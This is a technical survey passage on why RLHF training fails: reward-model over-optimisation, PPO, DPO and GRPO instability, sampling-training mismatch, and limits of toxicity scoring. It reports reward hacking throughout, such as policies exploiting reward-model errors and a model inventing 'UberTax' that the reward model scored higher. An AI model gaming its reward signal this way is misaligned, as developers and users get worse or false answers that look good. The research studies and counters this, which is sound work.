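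When errors are normally distributed, a policy gains little reward by occasionally giving an answer with an extreme error. An error that occurs once in a million answers is about 4.8 standard deviations above the average, so giving that answer 1% of the time adds only about 0.05 standard deviations to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the best policy's true quality grow without limit.

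They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring strings but found none that would raise the average reward much at low KL divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of over 13 nats.

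These tests make the catastrophic case look unlikely for reward models like those two, but they do not show that the KL penalty makes training safe. The reassuring proof requires errors that are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say real errors seem to violate this condition. The decline Gao and colleagues measured is further evidence of this, since the gold score should have kept rising if the errors were independent and light-tailed. Future reward signals could also have heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues argue that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF so far.

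Capping the score is one fix for extreme errors, because a bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed, but it only partly fixes ordinary errors. In the example at the start of this section, if a cap cut the bad answer's score from 2 points to 1, the best policy at β = 0.2 would still give that answer 60% of the time.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers can also use iterative RLHF, in which they repeatedly collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, update the reward model and continue training. This should expose any errors the policy has begun to exploit.

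Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model for each round of optimisation. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, the final gold score is βd log k higher than if it covers the same distance in one round. At the distance where a single round would peak, that round gains βd, so four rounds would gain about 2.4 times as much. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as reliable as the first and that the distances covered in separate rounds add up. They expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

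Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, question whether retraining the reward model reliably corrects its errors. The policy writes the answers used to train the next reward model, so it influences its own future scores. Standard methods ignore this influence and treat the current reward model as fixed. In what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse, the policy concentrates on answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the error.

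The reward model's limited capacity may help explain how correct labels could reinforce a mistake. In small simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent what people wanted, and a larger reward model substantially improved standard training. A small network may be able to correct its scores for the newest answers only by distorting its scores for others.

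One remedy corrects the reward to account for the policy's effect on later reward models. A practical version compares the reward model's scores before and after its latest update. If an answer's score has just fallen, the reward model was probably overrating it, so the method lowers its reward. It raises the reward if the score has risen.

Gauthier and colleagues tried this on a language model with one billion parameters over 500 rounds, with another model supplying the preferences. A third model then compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The practical version beat standard training on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on 374, so it won 55% of the comparisons that were not ties. A version with direct access to the true preferences won 63% of such comparisons.

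The language-model result shows that the correction helped somewhat, but it does not show that standard training collapsed. The team also froze most of the reward model and retrained only its last part, which limited how much retraining could correct it. Large developers may retrain much more capable reward models, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often collapse occurs in practice. It does give them a reason to keep older comparisons in the data and to check each new reward model on answers the current policy did not write.

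### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A reward model's errors would do less harm if developers could detect doubtful scores and discount them during training. With an ensemble of reward models, they can treat differences between the models' scores as a sign that the scores may be unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

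Suppose three reward models give a flawed answer scores of 1, 1 and 7, and each gives a sound answer 2.5. Averaging the scores favours the flawed answer, 3 to 2.5. Using the lowest score favours the sound answer, 2.5 to 1. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance from the average also favours the sound answer, because the flawed answer's variance of 8 reduces its score to 2.2. Averaging alone cannot stop a policy from exploiting one model's large mistake, but using the lowest score can if at least one model does not make that mistake.

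No rule for combining the scores of several reward models helps if every model overrates the same flawed answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but some forms of it survived because every member made the same kind of error. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning. Separate pretraining is expensive, since pretraining is the costliest part of building a model.

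*Scalable Ensembling* cut the compute an ensemble needs by giving a single network three output layers in place of three complete reward models, and this also reduced over-optimisation under PPO. However, the three outputs share almost all of the network, so the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they will also share many errors. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that the reward model should predict a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single score. One formula then converts that distribution into the value used in training.

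All these methods need an uncertainty estimate that is high where the reward model is wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier work by Gleave and Irving in which estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error. They attributed this partly to the ensemble's members all being built from the same language model. When they used the estimates to choose which answers people should label next, the results were no better than choosing at random.

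*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tested an uncertainty penalty during PPO training. This small, single-author study used models on the scale of GPT-2 and 64 test prompts. Abahana compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) and classified each change by type of failure. In reward hacking, the reward model's score rises while an outside judge's score falls. In optimisation collapse, both scores fall. If the judge's score rises while the reward falls, the reward model has undervalued an improvement. The study records cases separately when its two outside judges, both language models, disagree about the direction of the change.

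Under aggressive PPO with no KL penalty, 14.5% of transitions were reward hacking. Subtracting a small multiple of the reward model's uncertainty from the reward reduced this to 11.3%, and a multiple five times as large reduced it to 10.9%. The 95% intervals for both reductions include zero. For the larger penalty, the interval runs from a fall of 9.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.3. Optimisation collapse was no rarer with the larger penalty (28 cases compared with 27).

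These results are consistent with either a useful effect or no effect, and Abahana presents them only as directional evidence. The study didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. It also counted very small changes, and excluding those below 0.2 points reduced the total number of reward-hacking cases across all settings from 127 to 86.

In one example, the uncertainty penalty failed to prevent over-optimisation. Asked about tax software, a model trained with the penalty first named two real products, H&R Block and TurboTax, but at a later checkpoint it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward model scored the later answer higher, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 out of 10 to 2 and 4.

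Developers often train on a fixed set of comparisons before moving to reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, for reasoning models, more conservative training in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second, contrary to the common assumption that staying close to the reference model early on makes reinforcement learning safer. The failure arose when the policy produced answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

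### Early stopping and fresh labels

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, and the findings of Gao and colleagues suggest that it may work as well as a KL penalty. However, developers cannot use the reward model's own score to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after the quality of the outputs has peaked. They need a second measure whose errors differ from the reward model's.

Bai and colleagues' second reward model, trained on comparisons held back from the first, takes few extra resources and can reveal mistakes that come from chance features of the data. It will not reveal errors that both halves of the data share, such as a general preference for confident answers. People judging the policy's current answers can catch more, if they know enough to recognise a bad answer.

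Abahana trained a simple statistical model to predict reward hacking before it occurred, using features such as the current scores and the length of the answer. It caught 79% of the cases in the test data, but only one in six of its warnings was correct. The test data came from the same prompts and training runs as its training data, so the model would probably do worse on a new run. A tool like this could help people choose which answers to review, but its warnings alone could not settle whether training should continue.

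Fresh labels on the policy's latest answers can show that quality has begun to fall and can help correct the reward model. For either use, developers need to look at more than the average. In 3 of the 12 settings that Abahana examined, average scores showed no reward hacking although it was occurring on individual prompts. If a hospital's supplier stopped training when average quality peaked, answers about children's drug doses might already have been getting worse for some time. To find out, clinicians would have to check those answers separately at each checkpoint the supplier was considering for release.

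## Why the policy update itself is unstable

Training can fail even when the reward model is good. In PPO, the policy learns from answers it has just written, and a critic that is still learning determines which tokens get the credit. A bad update to either model affects the next batch of answers, so errors can compound. In the worst case the run collapses, meaning performance drops sharply after a period of improvement and often doesn't recover.

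PPO uses four models: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the critic, which at each token predicts the remaining reward. Only the policy and the critic change during this stage, but all four have to work together. Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason PPO is hard to scale up.

### One step of PPO

In each training step, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability the policy assigned to each token it chose. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 answers at a time. The reward model gives each complete answer one score, and the software subtracts the KL penalty at each token.

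One score for a long answer doesn't reveal which tokens helped. PPO therefore estimates an advantage for each token, meaning how much better the result was than the critic expected. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, first measures how the critic's forecast changed at each token and then adds up the changes:

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

A(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …

Here V(t) is the critic's prediction just before token t, r(t) is any reward that arrives at that token, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1.

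Suppose an answer has three tokens and earns a reward of 1 at the end. The critic predicts a final reward of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 before the three tokens, so the changes across the tokens are 0.2, −0.4 and 0.8. With λ = 0, the second token has an advantage of −0.4 and the update makes it less likely, but with λ = 1 its advantage is +0.4 and the update makes it more likely. A low λ makes the advantage depend more on the critic, which may be wrong, while a high λ makes it depend more on the rewards received, which can vary a great deal between answers to the same prompt.

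The software then updates the policy on smaller groups of answers, 32 at a time in Zheng and colleagues' runs. After the first of these four updates, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio for each token, which is the new probability divided by the recorded one. It also clips the ratio to limit the size of the change:

objective for one token = min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

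Suppose the limit ε is 0.2 and a token has become twice as likely, so its ratio is 2. If its advantage is +1, the objective is the smaller of 2 and 1.2, which is 1.2. Making the token still more likely would not change that value, so the gradient is zero and the objective stops increasing the token's probability.

If the advantage is −1, the objective is the smaller of −2 and −1.2, which is −2. That value still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the probability back down. This is sensible because the token has become more likely even though it did worse than expected. Updates for other tokens can raise its probability, since all tokens share the same weights. But the objective has no lower limit when the advantage is negative. A ratio of 50 would give −50, and that one token could dominate the update.

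Clipping restrains how much the policy changes in each batch but not how much it changes overall, because every new batch starts with freshly recorded probabilities. If a token's probability rose by 20% in each of ten batches, it would end up about six times as high.

### Pattern collapse and PPO-max

Published PPO implementations differ in many small details, and Zheng and colleagues tested which ones matter. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on Chinese prompts, changing one part of the algorithm at a time and recording how the run developed. Their reward model was trained on human comparisons, so these results concern RLHF directly.

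Under standard PPO, the policy learned a few fixed ways of writing that earned unusually high scores. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern collapse. The reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but people and GPT-4 no longer judged higher-scoring answers to be better.

Neither the reward curve nor the loss curves measure the quality of the answers. The reward curve plots scores from the reward model, which the policy has learned to exploit. Many implementations rescale the advantages in the policy's loss to average zero in each group of answers, so the loss starts each batch near zero whether the answers are good or bad. The critic's loss falls when the critic predicts the rewards well, even if those rewards are wrong.

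The team compared good runs with bad ones and found that perplexity, answer length and KL divergence from the reference model were better warning signs. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token of a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The collapsed policy wrote longer answers with lower perplexity, as expected of a model repeating a formula, and its KL divergence rose.

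These measurements come from the policy's text and probabilities, so errors in the reward model can't hide a change in them. But they show only that the policy has changed, and a model that learns to give fuller medical answers will also write longer ones. Zheng and colleagues saw similar early shifts in length and perplexity under every method they tried. A sudden change is a good reason to have people read the answers, but it doesn't prove the run has failed.

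The team then tested possible remedies. Dividing rewards by their recent spread made little difference. Normalising the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range kept training steady for a while, but the same drift appeared in longer runs. Only a penalty on KL divergence or a bonus for entropy gave lasting stability. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so the bonus discourages the policy from settling on one pattern. Because the bonus was very sensitive to its settings, the team recommends the KL penalty.

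PPO-max, their final recipe, combines several measures:

- It normalises and clips rewards, using a running record of their average and spread, and then subtracts a KL penalty at each token.
- It starts the critic from the reward model's weights and trains it before the policy begins to change.
- It limits the size of gradients and of the critic's updates, and keeps only a small store of past answers.
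- It mixes in ordinary pretraining text, which reduces the loss of general language ability.

PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. Annotators preferred its answers on 44% of the English prompts that tested helpfulness, preferred the SFT model's on 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The team experimented mainly at one model size and prioritized stability over getting the best answers. They note that stable training does not guarantee a better model.

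### What the KL penalty stabilises

This finding seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' result that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping and did not improve the best true quality at a given distance from the reference model. But Gao and colleagues measured answer quality at each distance, while Zheng and colleagues asked whether a run would remain usable if it continued for a long time. A penalty can hold the policy close to the reference model for thousands of steps without correcting any of the reward model's errors.

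Keeping the policy close to the starting model is useful because developers can't rely on the reward curve and so may not know when to stop training. PPO's clipping can't keep it close, since it allows many small steps in the same direction.

The strength of the KL penalty also matters. Zheng and colleagues report that Anthropic used a weight of 0.001 and saw no significant effect, whereas Zheng's team used 0.05 and found the penalty critical. At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the smaller weight deducts 0.02 points from the reward and the larger deducts 1 point. The two teams' reward scales may differ, so the weights are not exactly comparable. With the stronger penalty, the policy's answers improved considerably while its KL divergence stayed close to zero.

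### Two faults in the critic

Zhou, Mang and colleagues found in *EasyPPO* (2026) that the critic alone can cause collapse. They trained models with nine billion parameters on programming, mathematics and multi-step search, where a program calculates the reward. They updated the policy only once on each batch of answers, so its ratios were about 1 and the clip had almost no effect, but standard PPO still became unstable. Their settings also stop the gradient for a token with a negative advantage once its ratio passes 3, which the ordinary clip does not do.

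One fault involves answers cut off at the length limit. Their scores are unreliable, so developers often exclude them from the policy's update. If developers also exclude them from the critic's training, training no longer directly pushes the policy to finish its answers.

Suppose truncated answers earn a reward of 0. A policy that finishes 90% of its answers and averages 0.5 on those has an overall average of 0.45. A second policy that finishes only 10% and averages 0.6 on those has an overall average of 0.06. Training that ignores truncated answers favours the second policy because its finished answers score higher. Zhou and colleagues observed this problem on programming tasks, where the average reward for finished answers rose while the share of truncated answers approached 100%.

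One remedy excludes truncated answers from the policy's update but keeps them in the critic's training. The critic then predicts the average reward over all answers. A finished answer usually scores above that prediction and gets a positive advantage, which encourages the policy to finish. This was the most stable of the three options compared, but rewards still dropped abruptly around step 160.

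The remaining instability came partly from noise. Rewards for answers to the same prompt may be nearly identical or vary widely, and the critic's average squared gradient grows with

(prediction error)² + variance of the reward

As the critic improves, the first term shrinks but the second does not. A prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 then contributes nine times as much noise as one with a standard deviation of 0.1. EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which evens out the prompts' influence. It also splits each batch into four parts when updating the critic, so an extreme answer can trigger the limit on gradient size for only a quarter of the batch.

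| Best score out of 100 | Standard PPO | EasyPPO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierCS) | 12.90 | 14.82 | 14.89% |
| Mathematics (AIME24) | 64.06 | 65.52 | 2.28% |
| Search (Search-R1) | 39.48 | 43.22 | 9.47% |

The table compares the best checkpoint from one run of each method, so it doesn't show what happened after the peak. The gains over the runner-up on each task were smaller, between 0.89 and 1.46 points. The stronger evidence for EasyPPO is that it never collapsed, while every rival method collapsed on at least one task. Zhou and colleagues repeated the programming experiment three times each with EasyPPO and with PPO that excluded truncated answers only from the policy's update. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the three PPO runs did. Three runs are too few to estimate how often either method fails.

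The team also tracked explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that the critic predicts. It rose steadily under EasyPPO and swung sharply under the other methods. But a high value doesn't always mean training is going well. Under one of those other methods, the critic came close to perfect prediction only after the policy had collapsed, perhaps because a collapsed policy's rewards are easy to predict.

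### DPO removes the loop

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids critic failures by having no critic. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms of the exact solution of the RLHF objective and rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so Z(x), which depends on the prompt alone, cancels and nobody has to compute it. What remains is a loss that developers can calculate directly from a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l:

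loss = −log sigmoid(β log(policy(w) / reference(w)) − β log(policy(l) / reference(l)))

DPO removes the sampling loop, so it needs only the policy and the reference model and doesn't compute advantages or clipped ratios. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes DPO as more stable than PPO and needing less compute, and reports that it has matched or beaten PPO at controlling sentiment and summarising. However, DPO can still over-optimise.

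DPO also introduces a new fault, because its loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose both start with a probability of 10% and β is 0.1. If training reduces the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. Training appears to be improving the model, but the preferred answer is half as likely as before, and almost 15 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared.

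*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes likelihood displacement, in which training moves probability away from the preferred answer. This is benign if the probability moves to answers about as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, including answers with the opposite meaning. The paper found catastrophic cases even when the model was trained on a single prompt with one-token answers, so the problem doesn't require long answers or conflicting examples.

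*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers also fell sharply on test prompts outside the training data.

Likelihood displacement could be dangerous in safety training. Suppose both answers to a request for a poison recipe are refusals, one polite and one abrupt. They share much of their wording, so making the abrupt refusal less likely may also make the polite one less likely. Some of the lost probability could then go to answers that supply the recipe, and a developer who watched only the loss would not notice.

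### GRPO compares answers within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, keeps the sampling loop but drops the critic. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO then uses the same clip as PPO, usually with a KL penalty. If one of 16 answers to a maths problem is correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, the advantages are zero and the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy.

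Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a mistake in the last line also counts against correct reasoning before it. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which occurs on hard tasks where most answers in a group fail. Training makes the failed answers less likely, but with few successes to reinforce, the probability spreads over many other tokens and the policy becomes more random. To counter this, they multiply positive advantages by three. Their full method improved results on maths and agent tasks by 5% to 52% over the baselines, though it also changed how the policy found and learned from successful answers.

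*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports collapses in runs that used GRPO to shorten a model's reasoning. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and gave a bonus for brief correct answers. Some runs also adjusted the reward for wrong answers according to their length. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy and average tokens per answer.

| Training step | Bonus only, first run | Bonus only, second run | Small length term on wrong answers |
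|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 |

Answer length gave an earlier warning of collapse than accuracy did. At step 400 the three runs were almost equally accurate, but answers in the two that later collapsed had already become about half as long.

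Lee and colleagues attribute the instability to dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only by length. Dividing by the resulting tiny standard deviation inflates the advantages, so a difference of a few tokens can count as much as the difference between right and wrong. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9, although Lee and colleagues describe the advantages as growing without limit.

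The team's evidence for the exact cause of collapse is weaker than its evidence that collapse occurs. All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, but so did one of the two runs without it. The formula given for these runs also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, whereas the team's explanation assumes the reverse. The team's remedy gives the bonus only to correct answers and reduces it when accuracy drops. It cut token use by 62% on MATH-500 while keeping accuracy close to the original.

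GRPO-style training can also collapse when the model supplies its own reward. *M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reproduced a method that treats the most common answer in a group as correct. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 61.5% to 79.2% at the best checkpoint, then fell to 47.5% by the end of training. Sampling more answers per prompt delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

In these runs, entropy fell sharply early on, so the policy became confident too soon. Researchers use the term "entropy collapse" both for this and for the opposite change that Shi and colleagues describe, and developers need to watch for both. Bai and colleagues added votes from a slowly changing copy of the policy and discarded answers with unusually low entropy. With these changes, accuracy at the end of training was 79.75%.

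### When sampling and training software disagree

PPO and GRPO both need the probability of each token the policy sampled. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate gradients with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load identical weights.

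Rounding makes the policy update unstable. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding it again changes nothing. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01. Different programs add numbers in different orders, and *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) shows that they may also round at different points in the calculation.

Suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 5% and the training program gives it 6%. If the PPO ratio compares these two numbers, it is already 1.2, the usual clip limit, before any update to the policy. Small differences can also compound over a long answer. If the training program's probability were 0.1% higher at each of 1,000 tokens, the whole answer would appear 2.7 times as likely. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

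*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a mismatch between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training programs can destabilize training. Its baseline was a sampling program built to match the training program's probabilities exactly. Using this baseline, the paper identified the mismatch alone as a significant trigger of collapse.

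One common correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by the training program's probability for that token divided by the sampling program's. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes versions that cap extreme values or leave out unreliable tokens. These corrections can reduce bias in the gradient, but *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out that the weights are still optimized for the training program, while users receive answers from the sampling program.

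The same paper recommends using the FP16 number format in both programs instead of the common BF16. BF16 covers a wider range of values, but FP16 represents them in steps eight times finer. Other teams rewrite the low-level routines so that both programs calculate in the same order.

Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch grows during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that it is not constant and halves the learning rate at intervals to control it. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the numerical part stays roughly fixed. The two papers may be measuring different things, since the second separates rounding from the use of outdated weights, which is common when sampling and training run at the same time.

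The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If two experts have almost equal router scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model uses. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that the two programs then run the same token through different experts, which widens the gap between their outputs.

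*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies differences in expert routing between sampling and training as the main source of instability in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Recording the experts chosen during sampling and using the same ones in training substantially reduced the mismatch and stabilized the runs.

*PR2* (2026) warns, however, that replaying the routes may keep gradients from reaching experts that an updated router would have chosen. *Router Drift Control* (2026) instead leaves out answers whose routes have changed a lot and lets the current router choose experts for the rest. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that GRPO is more prone to instability in mixture-of-experts models and reduced the instability by accounting for shifts in routing.

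### What carries over to human feedback

Apart from the work of Zheng and colleagues and the DPO studies, most of this evidence comes from training on reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answers. The mismatch between programs should carry over almost completely to RLHF, because it arises before the answer is scored. DPO avoids the effect on sampled training data, but people using a DPO-trained model may still receive answers from software other than that used in training. A hospital's supplier should therefore run its safety tests on the software that will serve the hospital.

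Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, found numerical failures when they ran PPO with a learned reward model. Their preference data were artificial, with rejected texts that were cut short, shuffled or taken from another example. In policies with fewer than 200 million parameters, BF16 arithmetic produced probability ratios above one million in the first few steps. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic solved this. The team also skipped groups of answers with an average probability ratio above 5 and restored the previous weights after an invalid result.

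Another failure was harder to notice. The policy was supposed to learn through an adapter, a small set of added weights, but some software marked the adapter as untrainable. The program kept generating answers and reporting losses even though the policy never changed.

The critic's sensitivity to noise probably carries over to RLHF as well. Reward models give continuous scores, as did the programming task on which EasyPPO made its largest relative gain, and scores will vary much more for some prompts than for others. Truncation should matter less in short conversations than in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. Zhou and colleagues did not test either point with a learned reward model.

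GRPO's division by the standard deviation could cause more trouble with human feedback than with checkable answers. A program that checks answers often gives every answer in a group the same reward, and the policy then learns nothing from that group. A reward model almost never produces exact ties. If its scores for a group range only from 2.30 to 2.31, GRPO will still treat some answers as clearly better than others, although the differences may be only error.

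Collapse is also harder to notice without checkable answers, such as the test questions on which accuracy fell visibly in the maths experiments.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL divergence rise, answers get longer and perplexity falls | Pattern collapse | Ask people to compare current answers with the SFT model's |
| More answers hit the length limit while finished ones score better | Critic training leaves out truncated answers | Plot the average reward over all answers |
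| The critic's explained variance swings sharply | Prompts with noisy rewards dominate its updates | Compare gradient sizes for prompts with steady and varied rewards |
| DPO loss falls and preferred answers become less likely | Likelihood displacement | Sample new answers and read what has replaced the preferred ones |
| Answers shorten quickly under GRPO | The length reward is too strong, or groups have nearly equal rewards | Test accuracy, and inspect groups with a very small standard deviation |
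| Entropy falls steeply early in training | The policy has become confident too soon | Test it on questions with known answers |
| Entropy keeps rising | Failed answers dominate most groups | Count the successes in each group |
| Ratios differ from 1 before any update | Sampling and training software disagree | Score the same tokens in both programs with identical weights, and compare expert choices |
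| Ratios become enormous or invalid | Number format is too coarse | Repeat the step in 32-bit arithmetic |
| KL divergence stays at exactly zero | The trainable weights are frozen | Compare the weights before and after an update |

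## What RLHF has achieved against toxic output

Developers have used RLHF to reduce toxic language, such as insults, threats and slurs, since the first instruction-following models. Reported results range from no effect to a reduction in toxicity of more than 99%. Much of this range comes from differences in the prompts, the scoring and the models that researchers compared.

### How researchers measure toxicity

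*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced what became the standard test for toxic output. Its prompts are the first halves of 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic themselves. A language model continues each prompt, such as "The hazing got the team suspended for an entire year, so", for up to 20 tokens.

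The Perspective API then gives the continuation a score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched this free online service in 2017, and newspapers used it to moderate comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

A model may continue the same opening harmlessly one time and offensively the next, so Gehman and colleagues collected 25 continuations for each prompt. They reported two figures:

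- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

GPT-3, which had not yet been trained on human feedback, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on non-toxic prompts. For half of the non-toxic prompts, at least one of the model's 25 continuations was toxic.

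Many later studies instead report the toxic fraction, which is the share of all continuations that are toxic and gives much smaller numbers. If each continuation had an independent 2.7% chance of being toxic, the toxic fraction would be about 2.7%, but the toxicity probability, which is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, would be 1 − 0.973²⁵, or about 50%. The measures based on 25 samples are more useful in high-stakes settings because they detect less common failures, but they will still usually miss one that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

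### What a toxicity score misses

The Perspective API scores a text by its wording, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the text is. It can miss calm instructions for making a poison, since these may contain no rude words. It can also give harmless text a high score. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) found that some of the answers with the highest toxicity scores came from innocent questions about language, such as a request for a word to replace "stupid".

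Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. The service scores a text without information about who is speaking to whom, so it often scores replies that condemn hatred as hateful and misses insults that depend on background knowledge. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, which doesn't matter for a 20-token continuation but leaves most of a long chatbot answer unexamined.

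Gehman and colleagues compared the service's toxicity scores with their own judgements. They agreed with the service on 88 of 100 web documents but only 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2, which suggests that the scores are less reliable for model-written text.

Researchers also disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues treated 0.5 as a 50% probability that the text was toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If that is right and only 1% of a model's outputs are toxic, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1%, and a score of 0.9 to about 8%. A count of outputs above 0.5 could then include many false alarms, especially for a model that is rarely toxic.

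### When the scorer changes

Jigsaw retrained the model behind the Perspective API without giving users version numbers, so the same text could receive different scores in different years. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the original prompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, and the number of full sentences in the most toxic band had fallen from 25,000 to about 5,000.

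Rescoring saved outputs from HELM, a public benchmark that covered 37 language models at the time, changed the toxic fraction for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. For one published method of reducing toxicity, expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% only because the scorer had changed. A developer who compares a new model with figures from an older paper could easily mistake such a change for progress.

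Jigsaw will close the Perspective API on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It accepted new access requests only until February 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study the old results, but they will not be able to score new outputs in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier that has both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures.

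### InstructGPT was less toxic only on request

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on 5,000 sentence openings, spread fairly evenly from harmless to very toxic. They presented each opening in three ways: alone, with a request to continue it politely and respectfully, and with a request to continue it as offensively as possible. The table shows average Perspective scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

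| Model | No request | Asked to be respectful | Asked to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, though its average toxicity score was only 16% lower. Without that request, it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when asked to be offensive, it was much more toxic.

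The training seems to have made the model better at following instructions of either kind. This fits the labelling rules, which put helpfulness first in the training data.

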